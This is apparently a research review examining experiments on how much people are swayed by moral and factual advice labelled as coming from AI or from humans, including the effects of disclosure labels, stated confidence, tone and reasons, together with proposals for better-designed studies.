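*Social influences in the digital era* (Riva, Aureli and Silvestrini, 2022) reports two studies comparing the influence of AI and human advisers. In the first, 156 people saw a picture for seven seconds and estimated the number of white dots in it. They were shown one estimate attributed to an AI and another attributed to a person, one 15% too high and the other 15% too low, and their own answers ended up closer to the AI's. In the second, another 102 people rated how well concepts suggested by an AI or a person fitted a set of evocative images, and they conformed more to the person. This looks like the expected interaction between adviser and type of question, but it comes from comparing different people doing different tasks, and neither task was moral.

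Lee, Oh and Jeong (2026), in *Conforming to AI vs. humans*, asked 354 adults in South Korea both objective questions, such as how many blue shapes were in an image, and subjective ones, such as whether a person in a picture looked cautious or flexible. Participants then saw four opinions attributed either to people or to well-known AI services, and answered again. The values were the same whichever source was named. The researchers' index of conformity differs from the weight of advice. If someone moves a fraction w of the way to the advice, the index equals w ÷ (2 − w), so a weight of 0.40 gives an index of 0.25.

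People conformed less on subjective questions than on objective ones, by 0.14 for AI opinions and about 0.11 for human ones. They conformed more to the AI than to humans on objective questions, by 0.06, and this lead was estimated at about 0.03 on subjective questions. The interaction was therefore 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.09, which includes both no interaction and one large enough to turn the AI's lead into a small deficit on subjective questions. When Lee and colleagues looked at narrower groups of questions, they found a significant AI lead only for counting shapes, and not for measurable questions about people, such as the length of someone's arm.

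*The Type of Task Matters* comes closest to a test with moral questions. Its 245 participants were shown answers attributed to AI or to humans for six tasks, including moral judgments, dot counting and knowledge questions. They conformed more to AI on dot counting and some of the knowledge questions, and more to humans on moral judgments, opinions and aesthetic evaluations, as research from 2018 and 2019 predicted. However, how objective people thought a task was didn't consistently predict their conformity, which casts some doubt on the explanation that Castelo and colleagues proposed. The results also compare AI with humans within each task, so AI could influence people less than humans do on moral questions and still influence them more on those questions than on dot counting.

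Other evidence gives less reason to think that people especially distrust machines on moral questions. In most experiments that label moral advice as coming from an AI or a person, the advice has roughly equal influence under either label. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, asked people to evaluate answers to objective and subjective economic questions and found no systematic preference for the human ones. Garcia and colleagues had participants read answers to moral and non-moral scenarios, some written by people and some by older language models of the GPT-3.5 family, and guess who had written each. Participants agreed less with answers they believed were an AI's, but the gap was largest for non-moral scenarios, at 0.67 standard deviations, compared with 0.31 and 0.50 for the two kinds of moral scenario. But participants were guessing, so some may have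 attributed an answer to an AI because they disliked it. Agreement with an answer also does not show whether it would change a participant's own judgment.

Across these experiments, influence varied more consistently with the kind of question than with the kind of adviser. Phillips and colleagues and Lee and colleagues found more influence on questions with a correct answer. *Mixing It Up* similarly found that people followed mixed groups of humans and machines more often on an analytical task than on a social one. If moral questions follow this pattern, advice from either an AI or a person will move people less on them than on factual questions. But moral questions may differ from other questions without a correct answer. A stranger's view that I am about to wrong my uncle might give me reason to reconsider, even though a stranger's rating of a film gives me little reason to change mine.

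### Which side the moral advice takes

The weight people give moral advice may also depend on which side it favours. Bostyn and Roets reported in 2017 that people judging moral dilemmas conformed more to a deontological majority than to a consequentialist one, which judges acts by their outcomes. They called this asymmetric moral conformity and explained it as a strategic shift away from consequentialist answers. But they collected judgments only after participants had seen the majority's view, so they couldn't observe whether anyone shifted.

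Hennig and Rebholz, in *Applying an Advice Taking Approach to Moral Cognition Research*, repeated the experiment with 242 people and found the same asymmetry. Deontological majorities made consequentialist judgments less common, while consequentialist majorities had no effect compared with a group that saw no majority. The researchers then ran a version with 483 people that also asked for a judgment beforehand. Both majorities influenced the final judgments in this version, and the overall effect was symmetrical. There was only weak evidence that deontological majorities specifically moved people who had started out consequentialist. These results come from the abstract of a conference talk that was later withdrawn, so they are provisional. If they hold up, they are a reason for caution about the judge–adviser design, because asking for a first answer may change how people respond to advice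 on a moral question.

Wolff found a similar asymmetry with individual advisers. When AI or human advice opposed people's first decisions on sacrificial dilemmas, those who had chosen the utilitarian option were especially likely to change their minds. This could mean deontological advice is more persuasive, or only that people are more likely to abandon utilitarian answers even without advice.

The subject of the moral question may also matter. Some research suggests that people conform mostly when they judge violations of social and decency norms, according to *Seedcorn Grant Report* by Bocian, Gonidis and Everett. The same participants could therefore give advice a different weight in a study that used only trolley problems than in one that used only breaches of etiquette. To compare morality with fact, researchers need several kinds of moral question, with advice that favours each side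 equally often. They should also report the weight for each side separately, since an average of 0.25 could come from two weights of 0.25 or from 0.50 and 0.

### Factual benchmarks

The weight people give machine advice varies even when a question has a right answer. In three experiments with about 1,500 people, Bogert and colleagues asked participants how many people were in a photograph and gave them advice labelled as coming from either an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or the average guess of 5,000 other people. In the first experiment, where the advice was always correct, participants gave it about 0.11 more weight when it was labelled as the algorithm's and about 0.15 more when the question was hard. In all three experiments, the algorithm's advantage over the crowd was larger on hard questions, by just under 0.04. Bogert and colleagues note that earlier studies had found that difficulty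 either had no effect on people's preference for algorithmic advice or reduced it.

If people find the moral questions in a study harder than the factual ones, difficulty alone could lead them to give all advice more weight and add slightly to the AI's advantage, which a researcher might mistake for an effect of morality. But difficulty may not mean the same thing in the two domains. An algorithm might avoid the miscounts that make a crowded photograph hard for people, but better counting can't resolve a dilemma that is hard because there are good reasons on both sides.

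*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) provides a more recent benchmark. As part of a university course, 69 people played city managers and forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a grant programme. The researchers had written all the recommendations in advance. The average weight of advice was 0.41 when it was attributed to a personal AI assistant, 0.44 for a human expert and 0.38 for an "enterprise" AI described as the city's own decision-support system. Everyone saw the advisers in the same order, with two rounds for each and feedback after every round, so the small differences in weight may reflect practice or the particular tasks.

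The figures also depend on the method. Liu and Sinchaisri averaged individual ratios, after dropping cases where the advice was within five units of the first forecast and truncating the remaining ratios to between 0 and 1. They also tried fitting one weight to all the forecasts for each adviser, which gives more influence to cases where the advice was far from the first forecast. With this method, the weights for the same rounds were 0.55 for both the personal AI and the human expert, and 0.65 for the enterprise AI. This moves the enterprise AI from last to first, although the wide confidence intervals overlap.

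Comparing the 0.41 for a personal AI with the 0.11 calculated earlier for egoistic advice on the laptop case does not establish that AI advice has about a quarter of the weight on moral questions. The 0.11 depends on placing the advice at the very end of the slider. The forecasters also received numerical advice, earned a score for accuracy and learned after each round how well they had done, whereas participants in the laptop experiment had no score to improve. And because there is no comparable laptop figure for a human adviser, even a precise gap between the two numbers would not show whether a friend's advice loses just as much weight when the question is about a promise rather than grant applications.

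## Comparing advice labelled as AI with advice labelled as human

A friend and a chatbot would probably give different advice on the same moral decision, so a difference in their influence might come from the wording rather than the source. Researchers can separate the two by giving everyone the same text and changing only the source label. If these experiments show that people give the same words less weight when they know a machine wrote them, then requiring AI systems to identify themselves would offer some protection against bad advice.

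In the experiments so far, the AI label has had no consistent effect on people's moral judgments, but it has often lowered their ratings of the adviser.

### Measuring the effect of a label

In Landes and colleagues' first experiment, some participants read that their advice on the six everyday dilemmas came from ChatGPT-4o, and the others read that it came from "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy". GPT-4o had written all of it. The researchers randomly assigned both the label and the direction of the advice, which made four groups.

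The effect of the label on influence is a difference between two gaps:

label effect = (answers after altruistic advice − answers after egoistic advice, AI label) − (the same gap, human label)

Comparing the average answer under each label would not show how much weight people give the advice. Suppose that under the AI label answers average +20 after altruistic advice and 0 after egoistic advice, while under the human label they average +30 and −10. The overall average is +10 under both labels, but the advice makes a difference of 20 points under the AI label and 40 under the human one.

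Researchers usually also ask participants to rate the adviser. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, follows earlier work in defining trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and reliance as acting on that party's advice. A question such as "How trustworthy is this adviser?" measures stated trust. Only participants' judgments show reliance, so an experiment that collects ratings alone can't establish whether a label changes how much the advice influences people.

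### Effects on judgments

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, used this method three weeks after ChatGPT's release. They asked the chatbot several times, in different words, whether it is right to sacrifice one life to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, which gave them three answers on each side, all in ChatGPT's style. US participants then read one of these answers alongside either the switch or the footbridge dilemma and gave their judgment. The researchers attributed the answer either to ChatGPT, described as a chatbot that "uses deep learning to talk like a human", or to an unnamed moral adviser.

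The advice affected judgments on both dilemmas under both labels. In the footbridge dilemma, most people approved of pushing the man after reading an argument for it and disapproved after reading an argument against it, even when they knew the argument came from ChatGPT. Krügel and colleagues describe the effect as almost the same under the two labels.

Their statistics don't rule out a sizeable difference, however. In the footbridge dilemma, the effect of the label narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054). The reported test statistics imply that advice from ChatGPT had about 70% as much effect as advice from the moral adviser, in the units of the statistical model, with a 95% interval from just under 40% to 100%. In the switch dilemma, the corresponding estimate is about 120%, but it is even less certain (p = 0.622). The experiment gives good evidence that people don't ignore moral advice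 from a chatbot, but much weaker evidence that they give it as much weight as a person's.

The researchers also analysed only 767 of the 1,851 people they recruited, because the other 59% did not correctly identify both the adviser and the advice afterwards. Everyone in the analysis had therefore noticed the label, which is useful in a test of labels. But the researchers excluded people after they had read the advice, so random assignment no longer guarantees that the groups were alike. If people who rejected the advice were more likely to forget what it said, excluding them made the advice look more persuasive than it was.

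Landes and colleagues also found no significant label effect (p = 0.70). The gap between the altruistic and egoistic groups was about 13 points under one label and 15 under the other. The 95% interval for that 2-point difference extends about 11 points either way, so the label could still have an effect nearly as large as that of the advice itself. The sample of 189 was large enough to show that advice mattered, but a label effect would have had to be about 15 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

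*What Should (A)I Do?*, a dissertation by Wolff (2026), reports the largest set of comparisons, from four experiments. In the first, 1,168 people, most of them students, faced nine dilemmas. Some received a recommendation with a short argument, attributed to either an AI or a human moral expert, and a control group received no advice. Deontological advice raised the odds of a deontological choice by 75% under the AI label and 78% under the human one. Utilitarian advice had no clear effect under either label. Three of the nine dilemmas were non-moral, such as whether to travel by train or bus, so these averages don't describe moral choices alone.

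Participants' choices matched the advice 54.8% of the time under the AI label and 54.1% under the human label. Someone who ignored the advice would still match it half the time, because there were two options and the advice favoured one at random. The advice therefore raised agreement by only 4 or 5 percentage points. According to Wolff's statistical model, replacing the AI label with the human one would change the matching rate by between a fall of 4 points and a rise of 1.5. This range is narrow in absolute terms, but a 4-point fall would remove most of the advice's effect.

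The other three experiments varied the situation:

- **Everyday dilemmas.** The second experiment varied whether the dilemmas involved close or distant people. Both altruistic and egoistic advice changed decisions. Social closeness affected how persuasive the advice was overall, but AI and human advice remained about equally influential.
- **Two advisers at once.** In the third, participants received advice from an AI and a human together. When the advisers agreed, people mostly followed them. When they disagreed, people chose according to what the advice said and how helpful they found it, with no general preference for either source.
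- **Decisions already made.** In the fourth, participants decided before they saw any advice. Advice against their first decision made them less likely to keep it, and AI and human advisers again had similar effects.

The third experiment is an especially useful test of preferences between sources because its two advisers disagreed, so even a slight preference could decide whose advice people followed. With a single adviser, someone who slightly prefers humans may still follow the AI because there is no alternative. Wolff found no preference between the sources on average, but people who were more accepting of AI were more likely to follow the AI, and people who saw themselves as similar to the human adviser were more likely to follow the human. In the first experiment, where each participant had one adviser, acceptance of AI didn't predict who followed the advice. Attitudes to AI may therefore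 matter more when people choose between advisers than when they react to just one.

Across these studies, the differences between labels are mostly small and do not consistently favour either adviser. The studies would probably have detected a large, general reluctance to follow AI moral advice, but they could have missed a modest one, especially on dilemmas like the footbridge.

### Whether people notice the influence

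Krügel and colleagues also asked participants whether they would have made the same judgment without the advice, and 80% said they would. That figure alone doesn't show that anyone was mistaken, because advice can shift a group's average without changing most members' judgments.

The judgments participants said they would have made without the advice are better evidence. Participants were randomly assigned the advice they read, so the groups should have held similar views beforehand. Suppose 60% approve of the sacrifice after reading an argument for it and 30% after reading an argument against it. If people could accurately discount the advice, roughly the same share of each group, perhaps 45%, would say they would have approved without it. In the experiment, these reported judgments still differed according to the advice, on both dilemmas and under both labels. Participants had come to regard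 the position they read as their own, even though ChatGPT could just as easily have argued against it.

Participants thought other people were easier to influence than they were. Only 67% said the other participants would have made the same judgment without advice, and 79% considered themselves more ethical than the others.

Participants may have understated the advice's influence partly because of how they wanted to appear. It is embarrassing to admit that a paragraph from a chatbot decided a question of life and death, and they had just committed themselves to an answer. An experimenter could reduce this problem by collecting a first judgment and later paying participants to recall it accurately. If people who had changed their minds still remembered their first answer as closer to the advice than it was, that would be stronger evidence that they hadn't noticed the change.

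Researchers can't measure influence by asking people about it. Even if four out of five users say in a survey that a chatbot doesn't affect their moral views, it could still have a substantial effect.

### Ratings of the adviser

Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, found clear algorithm aversion in four experiments with 2,604 participants in total. In the first, 1,008 people in the UK read about either human or AI advisers who had considered sacrificial dilemmas, such as whether to smother a crying baby so that enemy soldiers would not find a group in hiding. Human and AI advisers gave the same short justifications, based on either the greater good or the duty not to kill.

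Participants trusted the AI advisers less than the human ones and were less willing to trust them on other issues. They would also have blamed someone more for following an AI's advice. But they gave their own judgment only before reading the advice, so the experiment can't show whether the AI influenced them less.

The ratings also depended on the advice. When one person's death was the means of saving others, participants had less trust in advisers who gave the utilitarian advice to sacrifice that person, whether the adviser was human or AI. When the death was a side effect, they had more trust in utilitarian advisers, partly because they were more likely to agree with the advice. After allowing for agreement, Myers and Everett found that people trusted non-utilitarian advisers more in both kinds of case. In later experiments, people expected AI advisers to be utilitarian. The University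 of Kent's summary of the research, *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, adds that people distrusted advisers who put the welfare of many strangers ahead of that of people closer to home.

The same pattern appears outside the UK. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a digest of a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, reports that people generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones, particularly when the advice was utilitarian. It also reports that participants still tended to move their judgments towards the AI's advice, especially when it was deontological. This is good evidence that AI advice can influence people who trust AI less than they trust humans. It doesn't show that human and AI advice had equal influence, which would require comparing how far each moved people.

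Other comparisons are less uniform. In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021), people rated a robot's competence above a human's when the adviser recommended acting, at 5.15 compared with 4.66 on a scale from 0 to 7. When the adviser recommended doing nothing, the robot scored 3.86 and the human 4.19, a difference that could have been due to chance. According to a research summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, participants from India had more confidence in the competence of human advisers, while those from OECD countries had more confidence in AI. Neither group, however, showed much preference for one kind of expert's advice over the other's.

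These results fit the view in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) that trust in AI varies between systems, people and contexts, and is not a single thing. A rating from one study therefore can't show people's attitude to AI advice in general.

### Choosing between an expert and an AI

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, asked people to choose between sources. They used 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, and had GPT-4 write replies in his style. In a pilot study, readers including clergy and academics rated Appiah's and GPT-4's replies about equally useful without knowing who had written which.

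In the main experiment, 642 people were divided among three conditions. Participants who saw only the dilemmas chose AI over a human expert for advice in 27.4% of cases. Those who saw replies from both, labelled by source, preferred the AI's reply in 46.8% of cases, and those who saw the same replies without labels preferred it in 53.7%.

Some of the increase between the first two figures may come from a change in the question's wording, as Meincke and colleagues acknowledge. People who hadn't seen the replies said whom they would rather receive advice from, while those who had seen them said which was more useful to the person who had written to the column. Someone could want a human adviser and still find the AI's reply more useful, so these two figures alone don't establish that reading good advice overcomes much of people's aversion to AI. The second and third figures are comparable because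 participants answered the same question about the same replies. Showing the sources therefore reduced the share choosing the AI by about 7 percentage points.

Participants also rated each reply's usefulness from 1 to 7. The statistical model gives these averages:

| Reply written by | Sources shown | Sources hidden |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 4.90 | 5.05 |
| Human expert | 5.18 | 4.94 |

Showing the sources lowered the AI's rating by 0.15 and raised the expert's by 0.24. The fall in the AI's rating was not statistically significant by itself. Much of the apparent aversion to the AI may therefore be respect for an expert. To separate the two, researchers could label one reply as the work of an ordinary reader, or show the source of only one reply at a time.

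Also, participants chose between the two replies by how useful they would be to someone else. They didn't say what the letter writer should do, either before or after reading the replies, so the 7 points measure a change in which reply they preferred, not a change in moral judgment.

### Why trust and influence come apart

Landes and colleagues' experiment gives the clearest sign that a label can affect people's ratings without affecting how much the advice influences them. Participants rated the philosopher's advice as more reliable than ChatGPT's (57.6 compared with 51.1 on a 100-point scale) and considered the philosopher more trustworthy when the advice was altruistic. But the label made no detectable difference to their ratings of how good the advice itself was (p = 0.92) or to their judgments.

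To rate an adviser's reliability, people have to think about what advice it would give on other occasions, but deciding what the laptop seller should do requires only a view of this case. People can therefore reasonably agree with an adviser in one case without trusting its future advice. Myers and Everett's results support this explanation. Even among participants who agreed with the advice, those advised by an AI expected to agree with their adviser less often in future than those advised by a human.

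In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study with military cadets, about half of the participants moved towards the utilitarian option after receiving advice, whether it came from a robot or a human. One participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer", though others agreed with the robot's recommendation and gave their own reasons for it.

Ratings also reflect whether people like the recommendation. Landes and colleagues' participants rated the quality of altruistic advice at 78.9 on average and egoistic advice at 39.2. Yet in the second experiment, egoistic advice moved judgments by more points than altruistic advice did. Even when the source is the same, people's ratings of advice can be a poor guide to how much it affects them.

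These studies don't explain why the label has so little effect on judgments. People might judge advice by its content, regardless of who wrote it. The equal quality ratings in Landes and colleagues' experiment support this, as does Wolff's finding that people were more likely to revise decisions when they found the advice helpful. But people who have changed their minds have a reason to call the advice helpful, so their changed decisions may partly explain why they rated it that way. Meincke and colleagues' participants also rated identical replies differently once they knew the sources. And Krügel and colleagues found in 2025 that a bare recommendation had no less influence than one with arguments, which suggests that people don't follow advice only because its arguments convince them.

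Wolff prefers the explanation that advice works as a mental shortcut, sparing people the effort of resolving a difficult conflict. This fits both the influence of bare recommendations and people's failure to notice that influence, but it doesn't by itself predict that labels will be irrelevant. In the standard psychological account of persuasion, people who aren't thinking hard about an argument rely more on cues such as the source's credibility, so the philosopher's doctorate should have made the human advice more influential. The explanation works only if the shortcut is to accept any recommendation that seems good enough, regardless of its source. An experiment could test this by giving some participants a distracting task. Distraction should make the label matter more if people use the source as a shortcut, but should make them follow both advisers more if any recommendation will do.

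The labels may also have been too weak. Some participants may skim past the line naming the adviser, which would shrink the measured effect. If a label reduces the advice's influence by 10 points among those who notice it, but only 60% notice, the average reduction is 6 points. Inattention can't be the whole explanation, because Krügel and colleagues kept only people who could identify the adviser, and Landes and colleagues' participants rated the two advisers differently. However, the questions used to collect Landes and colleagues' ratings named the adviser, so they may have drawn attention to the label after participants had already made their judgments.

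Participants may also have noticed the human label but not believed it. In all three studies of judgments, an AI had written the "human" advice, and people who know ChatGPT's style may have recognised it. If enough participants in both groups thought the advice came from an AI, the labels could not have produced a difference between the groups. Garcia and colleagues found that people agreed less with answers they believed were an AI's, whoever had written them. This is a good reason to ask participants at the end who they think wrote the advice, and to include some advice that a person did write.

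The human adviser in these comparisons was usually an expert, such as a philosopher with a doctorate, so the advisers differed in academic training as well as in whether they were human. People may respect that training but doubt that philosophers understand family life. Even if an expert and a chatbot have equal influence, a friend who knows the people involved and will hear what happened could still have more.

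### Testing for equality

A nonsignificant difference between labels is not evidence that they have the same effect, particularly in a small study. To show that the effects are equivalent, researchers must decide in advance on the largest difference that wouldn't matter, then show that the data rule out anything larger. In the usual form of this equivalence test, they check that the entire 90% confidence interval for the label effect lies within the chosen limits.

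For Landes and colleagues' experiment, that interval extends about 9 points on each side of the 2-point estimate. If differences of up to 5 points (about a third of the effect of the advice) are too small to matter, the experiment can't establish equality, because the interval goes well outside those limits. If the labels made no difference, a study with the same design would need about 2,000 participants for an 80% chance of establishing equality within 5 points, and about 5,400 for 3 points.

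Asking participants for a judgment before they see the advice would reduce the number of participants needed, because much of the variation in final answers comes from what people already thought. If first and final answers correlated at 0.7, adjusting for the first would roughly halve that number. Using more dilemmas also helps, especially when researchers want to generalise. In Krügel and colleagues' experiment, the estimated effect of the label went in opposite directions on two versions of the trolley problem, so a precise estimate for one dilemma may not apply to another.

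The margin for treating two advisers as equal should be set relative to the effect of the advice. In Wolff's first experiment, with a margin of 4 percentage points, two advisers would count as equal even if one had almost no influence. A margin of 1 point would be more informative but would need a much larger sample.

### What disclosure can do

A rule requiring disclosure is based on the assumption that people will be more careful once they know they are dealing with an AI. In an interview with Jørgensen (2023), *How does ChatGPT deal with moral dilemmas?*, Ostermaier says his team told participants that ChatGPT imitates human language, but this didn't reduce its influence. That claim is slightly too strong, because the label may have reduced ChatGPT's influence in the footbridge dilemma. But even there, advice labelled as ChatGPT's reversed the majority's judgment. Wolff cites experiments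 by Leib and colleagues in which advice to cheat reduced honesty just as much when participants knew that an algorithm had written it.

On current evidence, a disclosure label may lower people's ratings of an adviser without much reducing the adviser's influence. A company or regulator that only asked users how much they trusted a chatbot could see trust fall and conclude that the label protected users. To find out whether it did, they would have to compare users' judgments with and without the label.

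Most experiments, including those by Krügel and colleagues, Landes and colleagues, and Wolff, compared an AI label with a human one. Without a disclosure rule, however, people would often see no label and have to guess the source. Some would correctly guess that it was an AI and learn nothing new from the label, so disclosure could have a smaller effect than switching from a human label to an AI one. A disclosure experiment should therefore include a group that sees the advice without a source, as Meincke and colleagues did, but it should measure participants' own judgments of the dilemma.

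Meincke and colleagues suggest that organisations might let people consider the arguments in AI advice before learning its source, though they recognise that this raises questions about manipulation. If the aim is to have good advice considered fairly, there is less reason to delay disclosure, because AI advice seems to influence people's judgments even when they know its source from the start. Delay might improve their opinion of the advice, but it would withhold information that many would want before reading it.

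Labels could still have a large effect by changing whether people read the advice. Suppose AI advice moves each reader by 10 points, and a label reduces the number of readers from 50 in every 100 people to 30. The average shift across all 100 falls from 5 points to 3, even though the advice still moves each reader by the same amount. Such a label may deter the participants who preferred a human expert before seeing any advice. Experiments in which everyone receives the advice can't detect this effect. A label also wouldn't help people who have already opened a chatbot to ask what to do, since they know they are talking to a machine.

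Krügel and colleagues recommend teaching people about the limitations of AI. In the interview, Ostermaier also suggests asking a chatbot for the arguments against its own recommendation, checking with another chatbot and talking to other people. Unlike a label, these steps show the user more than one view. The 2023 experiment didn't test them, but Wolff's third experiment gives some reason to expect them to help, because participants who saw conflicting advice had to choose between the recommendations and did so largely based on their content.

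## Varying the confidence and the reasons in the advice

Besides changing the source label, experimenters can keep the adviser the same and vary the stated confidence, tone or reasons in its advice. In the laptop case, a chatbot could recommend the $300 sale and add that it is 90% sure, word the recommendation warmly or coolly, or give as a reason that the uncle will probably understand.

Researchers have mostly varied the reasons given for moral advice, and these have changed people's moral judgments less than one might expect. On factual questions, people rely more on an AI that displays more certainty, but no published experiment appears to have varied the confidence stated in moral advice.

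Changing the reasons in advice can easily change its confidence by accident. Landes and colleagues' third experiment compared advice with good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons. On the laptop dilemma, the absurd text called the sale "definitely the best option", while the text without reasons began with "I recommend". Participants may have reacted partly to the word "definitely".

### The adviser's confidence and the judge's own

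A confidence cue is meant to change how sure the judge is of the adviser. Judges also differ in how sure they are of themselves, and this may affect how much advice they take.

Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked 200 US adults to plan four events, such as a dinner party and a staff retreat. Participants rated their confidence in their own planning and in the AI's, and could then ask to see a plan written by GPT-4. The odds of asking rose about fivefold with each standard deviation of confidence in the AI and fell about fivefold with each standard deviation of self-confidence. Confidence was a weaker guide to how much of the plan participants used once they had asked for it. They copied slightly more if they were more confident in the AI and slightly less if they were more confident in themselves,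 with differences of 0.02 to 0.03 per standard deviation on a similarity scale from 0 to 1.

These are correlations, and self-confident people may have been better planners. Advice can also affect people's confidence. In a second experiment with 300 people, Colombatto and colleagues randomly chose who received the AI's plan, and receiving it raised people's confidence in the AI and in themselves. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a large increase in confidence on factual questions, from an average of 29.6 without access to AI advice to 75.9 with it.

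An adviser can also signal confidence in its advice by staying silent when it is unsure. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) tested an AI that sometimes declined to advise, and the instructions described the advice it did give as high-confidence. The study found no evidence that this changed participants' confidence in their own first answers (p = 0.76). Any study of confidence cues needs to check this, because people who become less sure of themselves may take more advice even if their opinion of the adviser stays the same.

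### Displayed certainty on factual questions

On factual questions, how much weight people should give advice depends on the adviser's accuracy, so a confidence cue is useful when higher confidence goes with smaller errors.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to evaluate an AI's verdicts on eight claims, including one that a windmill never generates as much energy as it takes to build. Participants saw each verdict with a certainty percentage and could open two documents of evidence. They then chose between using the verdict and doing more research. They used the verdict 62.6% of the time when the certainty was above 50% and 46.5% of the time when it was below.

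The certainty figure alone may not explain the 16-point difference. Each claim had a fixed figure, so participants saw high figures on four claims and low figures on four others. The figures came from the model's actual uncertainty, which can be greater when the evidence conflicts, and participants could read that evidence for themselves. Since everyone saw a figure, the experiment also can't show whether high certainty encouraged reliance or low certainty discouraged it.

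It is also unclear what participants thought the number meant. The AI judged the windmill claim false "with 31% certainty". If that were the probability that the verdict was right, the claim would more likely be true than false. Few participants can have known that Warren and colleagues instead calculated certainty from entropy, which measures how evenly a model divides its probability among possible answers.

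### What a confidence figure could mean on a moral question

A percentage attached to moral advice is even more ambiguous. Suppose a chatbot recommends the $300 sale and adds that it is 70% sure. The figure could describe at least three different things:

| What the 70% describes | In the laptop case | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The facts | The uncle probably won't mind | Ask the uncle |
| The principle | The extra money probably outweighs the promise | No agreed method |
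| Agreement | About 70% of people would approve of the sale | Run a survey |

The judge should respond differently to uncertainty about the facts and uncertainty about what matters morally. One chatbot might put the chance that the uncle won't mind at 70%. It is 95% sure that the sale is acceptable if he doesn't mind, but only 15% sure if he does. Its overall confidence is 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.15 = 0.71. A second chatbot might assume that the uncle will mind and be 71% sure that the money matters more than his objection. Both would report 71%, but a phone call to the uncle would move the first chatbot's figure to 95% or 15%. The second's would stay at 71% if he confirmed that he minds.

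The share of people who agree with a recommendation is the easiest figure to verify, but someone who reads that 70% of people would sell may follow the majority without thinking the chatbot any more reliable. Developers could also measure how often a model repeats its recommendation when asked again. That would have been informative about ChatGPT in early 2023, when it gave answers both for and against sacrificing one person to save five, but a model can also give the same bad advice every time.

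Confidence is also different from strength of preference. An adviser could be 95% sure that keeping the promise is slightly better, or 60% sure that breaking it would be a serious wrong. If participants mistake a high confidence percentage for a position near the end of the slider, they may move further because the advice seems more extreme rather than because the adviser seems more reliable.

### The missing experiment on confidence

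A researcher could test confidence cues in moral advice by first asking participants to judge an everyday dilemma and say how sure they are. Participants would then read advice for one side, chosen at random, that includes "I am 95% sure", "I am 60% sure" or no statement of confidence. The rest of the text would stay the same. Assigning the percentages at random within each dilemma would avoid the problem of fixed figures in Warren and colleagues' experiment.

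For the two groups that see a percentage, the regression described earlier needs a term for confidence and another for its interaction with direction:

final judgment = a + b × first judgment + c × direction + d × confidence + e × direction × confidence + error

Direction is again coded as +½ or −½, and the adviser's stated confidence is coded as +½ for 95% and −½ for 60%. The coefficient e measures how much wider the gap between the altruistic and egoistic groups is at 95% confidence than at 60%.

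Such a study would have to be large. In Landes and colleagues' second experiment, the direction of the advice made a difference of 24 points. Given the variation in their data, the two percentage groups would need about 700 people in total to detect a halving of that difference with 80% power, and about 1,500 to detect a reduction of one third. The group with no percentage would require more people, but it would show whether high confidence strengthens the effect of advice or low confidence weakens it.

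The result is hard to predict. People might discount an unsure adviser, as they seem to on factual questions. But when a dilemma has good reasons on both sides, an adviser that reports 95% confidence could seem arrogant, and one that reports 60% could seem to have good judgment. Some participants should therefore see a figure with a stated meaning, such as the share of people who would agree, and everyone should say at the end what they took the figure to mean. Another group could read "I'm not sure, but…" instead of a percentage. Warren and colleagues cite earlier work in which such hedges reduced overreliance on AI, but hedges also change the tone of the advice.

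### Tone

Researchers have varied the tone of moral advice, but the available results are about people's opinions of the chatbot. Zhang and Zhao had 447 people in China chat about stress for twenty turns with a chatbot that was either warm, using emojis and expressions of care, or formal and efficient. Participants then read a dilemma that either did or didn't involve a risk of death, received a utilitarian or deontological answer from the chatbot, and rated the chatbot (Dolan, 2026, *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*).

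Tone alone had little effect on how capable participants thought the chatbot was of moral choice or moral feeling, but its effect varied with the stakes. When nobody's life was at risk, participants tended to find the warm chatbot more trustworthy and more capable of moral feeling. In life-or-death cases, they thought the formal chatbot was more capable of both moral choice and moral feeling, especially when it gave utilitarian advice. Zhang told Dolan that what matters is whether the style "fits the moral situation".

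This is a reason to test tone on more than one kind of dilemma, since a study using only trolley problems might find that warmth is a disadvantage. But the comparison doesn't isolate tone, because the formal chatbot may also have seemed more confident. Nor does the comparison show whether tone changed anyone's view of the dilemma, and people's trust in an adviser can differ from its influence on them.

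*Anger Speaks Louder* (2024) comes closer to testing influence, because it examines how an AI assistant's nonverbal emotional cues affect people's certainty about their decisions in moral dilemmas. But this is the confidence of the person making the decision, so an experiment of this kind can complement one on the adviser's stated confidence but can't replace it.

### Advice with and without reasons

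In a 2025 study by Krügel and colleagues, 1,269 people judged the footbridge dilemma after seeing either a bare recommendation or one with a short argument. The argument did not make the advice more effective. The researchers did not ask people for their judgment before giving the advice. The published version, *Justification optional*, is more cautious about why the argument made no difference, saying only that advice "might" offer an easy escape from a dilemma.

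In Landes and colleagues' third experiment, the 663 participants did judge a dilemma before reading advice on it. They asked a helpful chatbot two questions of their own and later read its egoistic advice on the dilemma. In the laptop case, one group read the familiar reasons about a fair market opportunity and an understanding uncle. A second group read a recommendation to sell, followed by a neutral restatement of the case to keep the text about as long. The third read that laptops can become sentient and feel underappreciated, and that fortune-telling squirrels favoured the higher price.

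| Reasons given | Average movement towards the advice |
|---|---|
| Good | about 10 points |
| None | 6.94 points |
| Absurd | −6.93 points |

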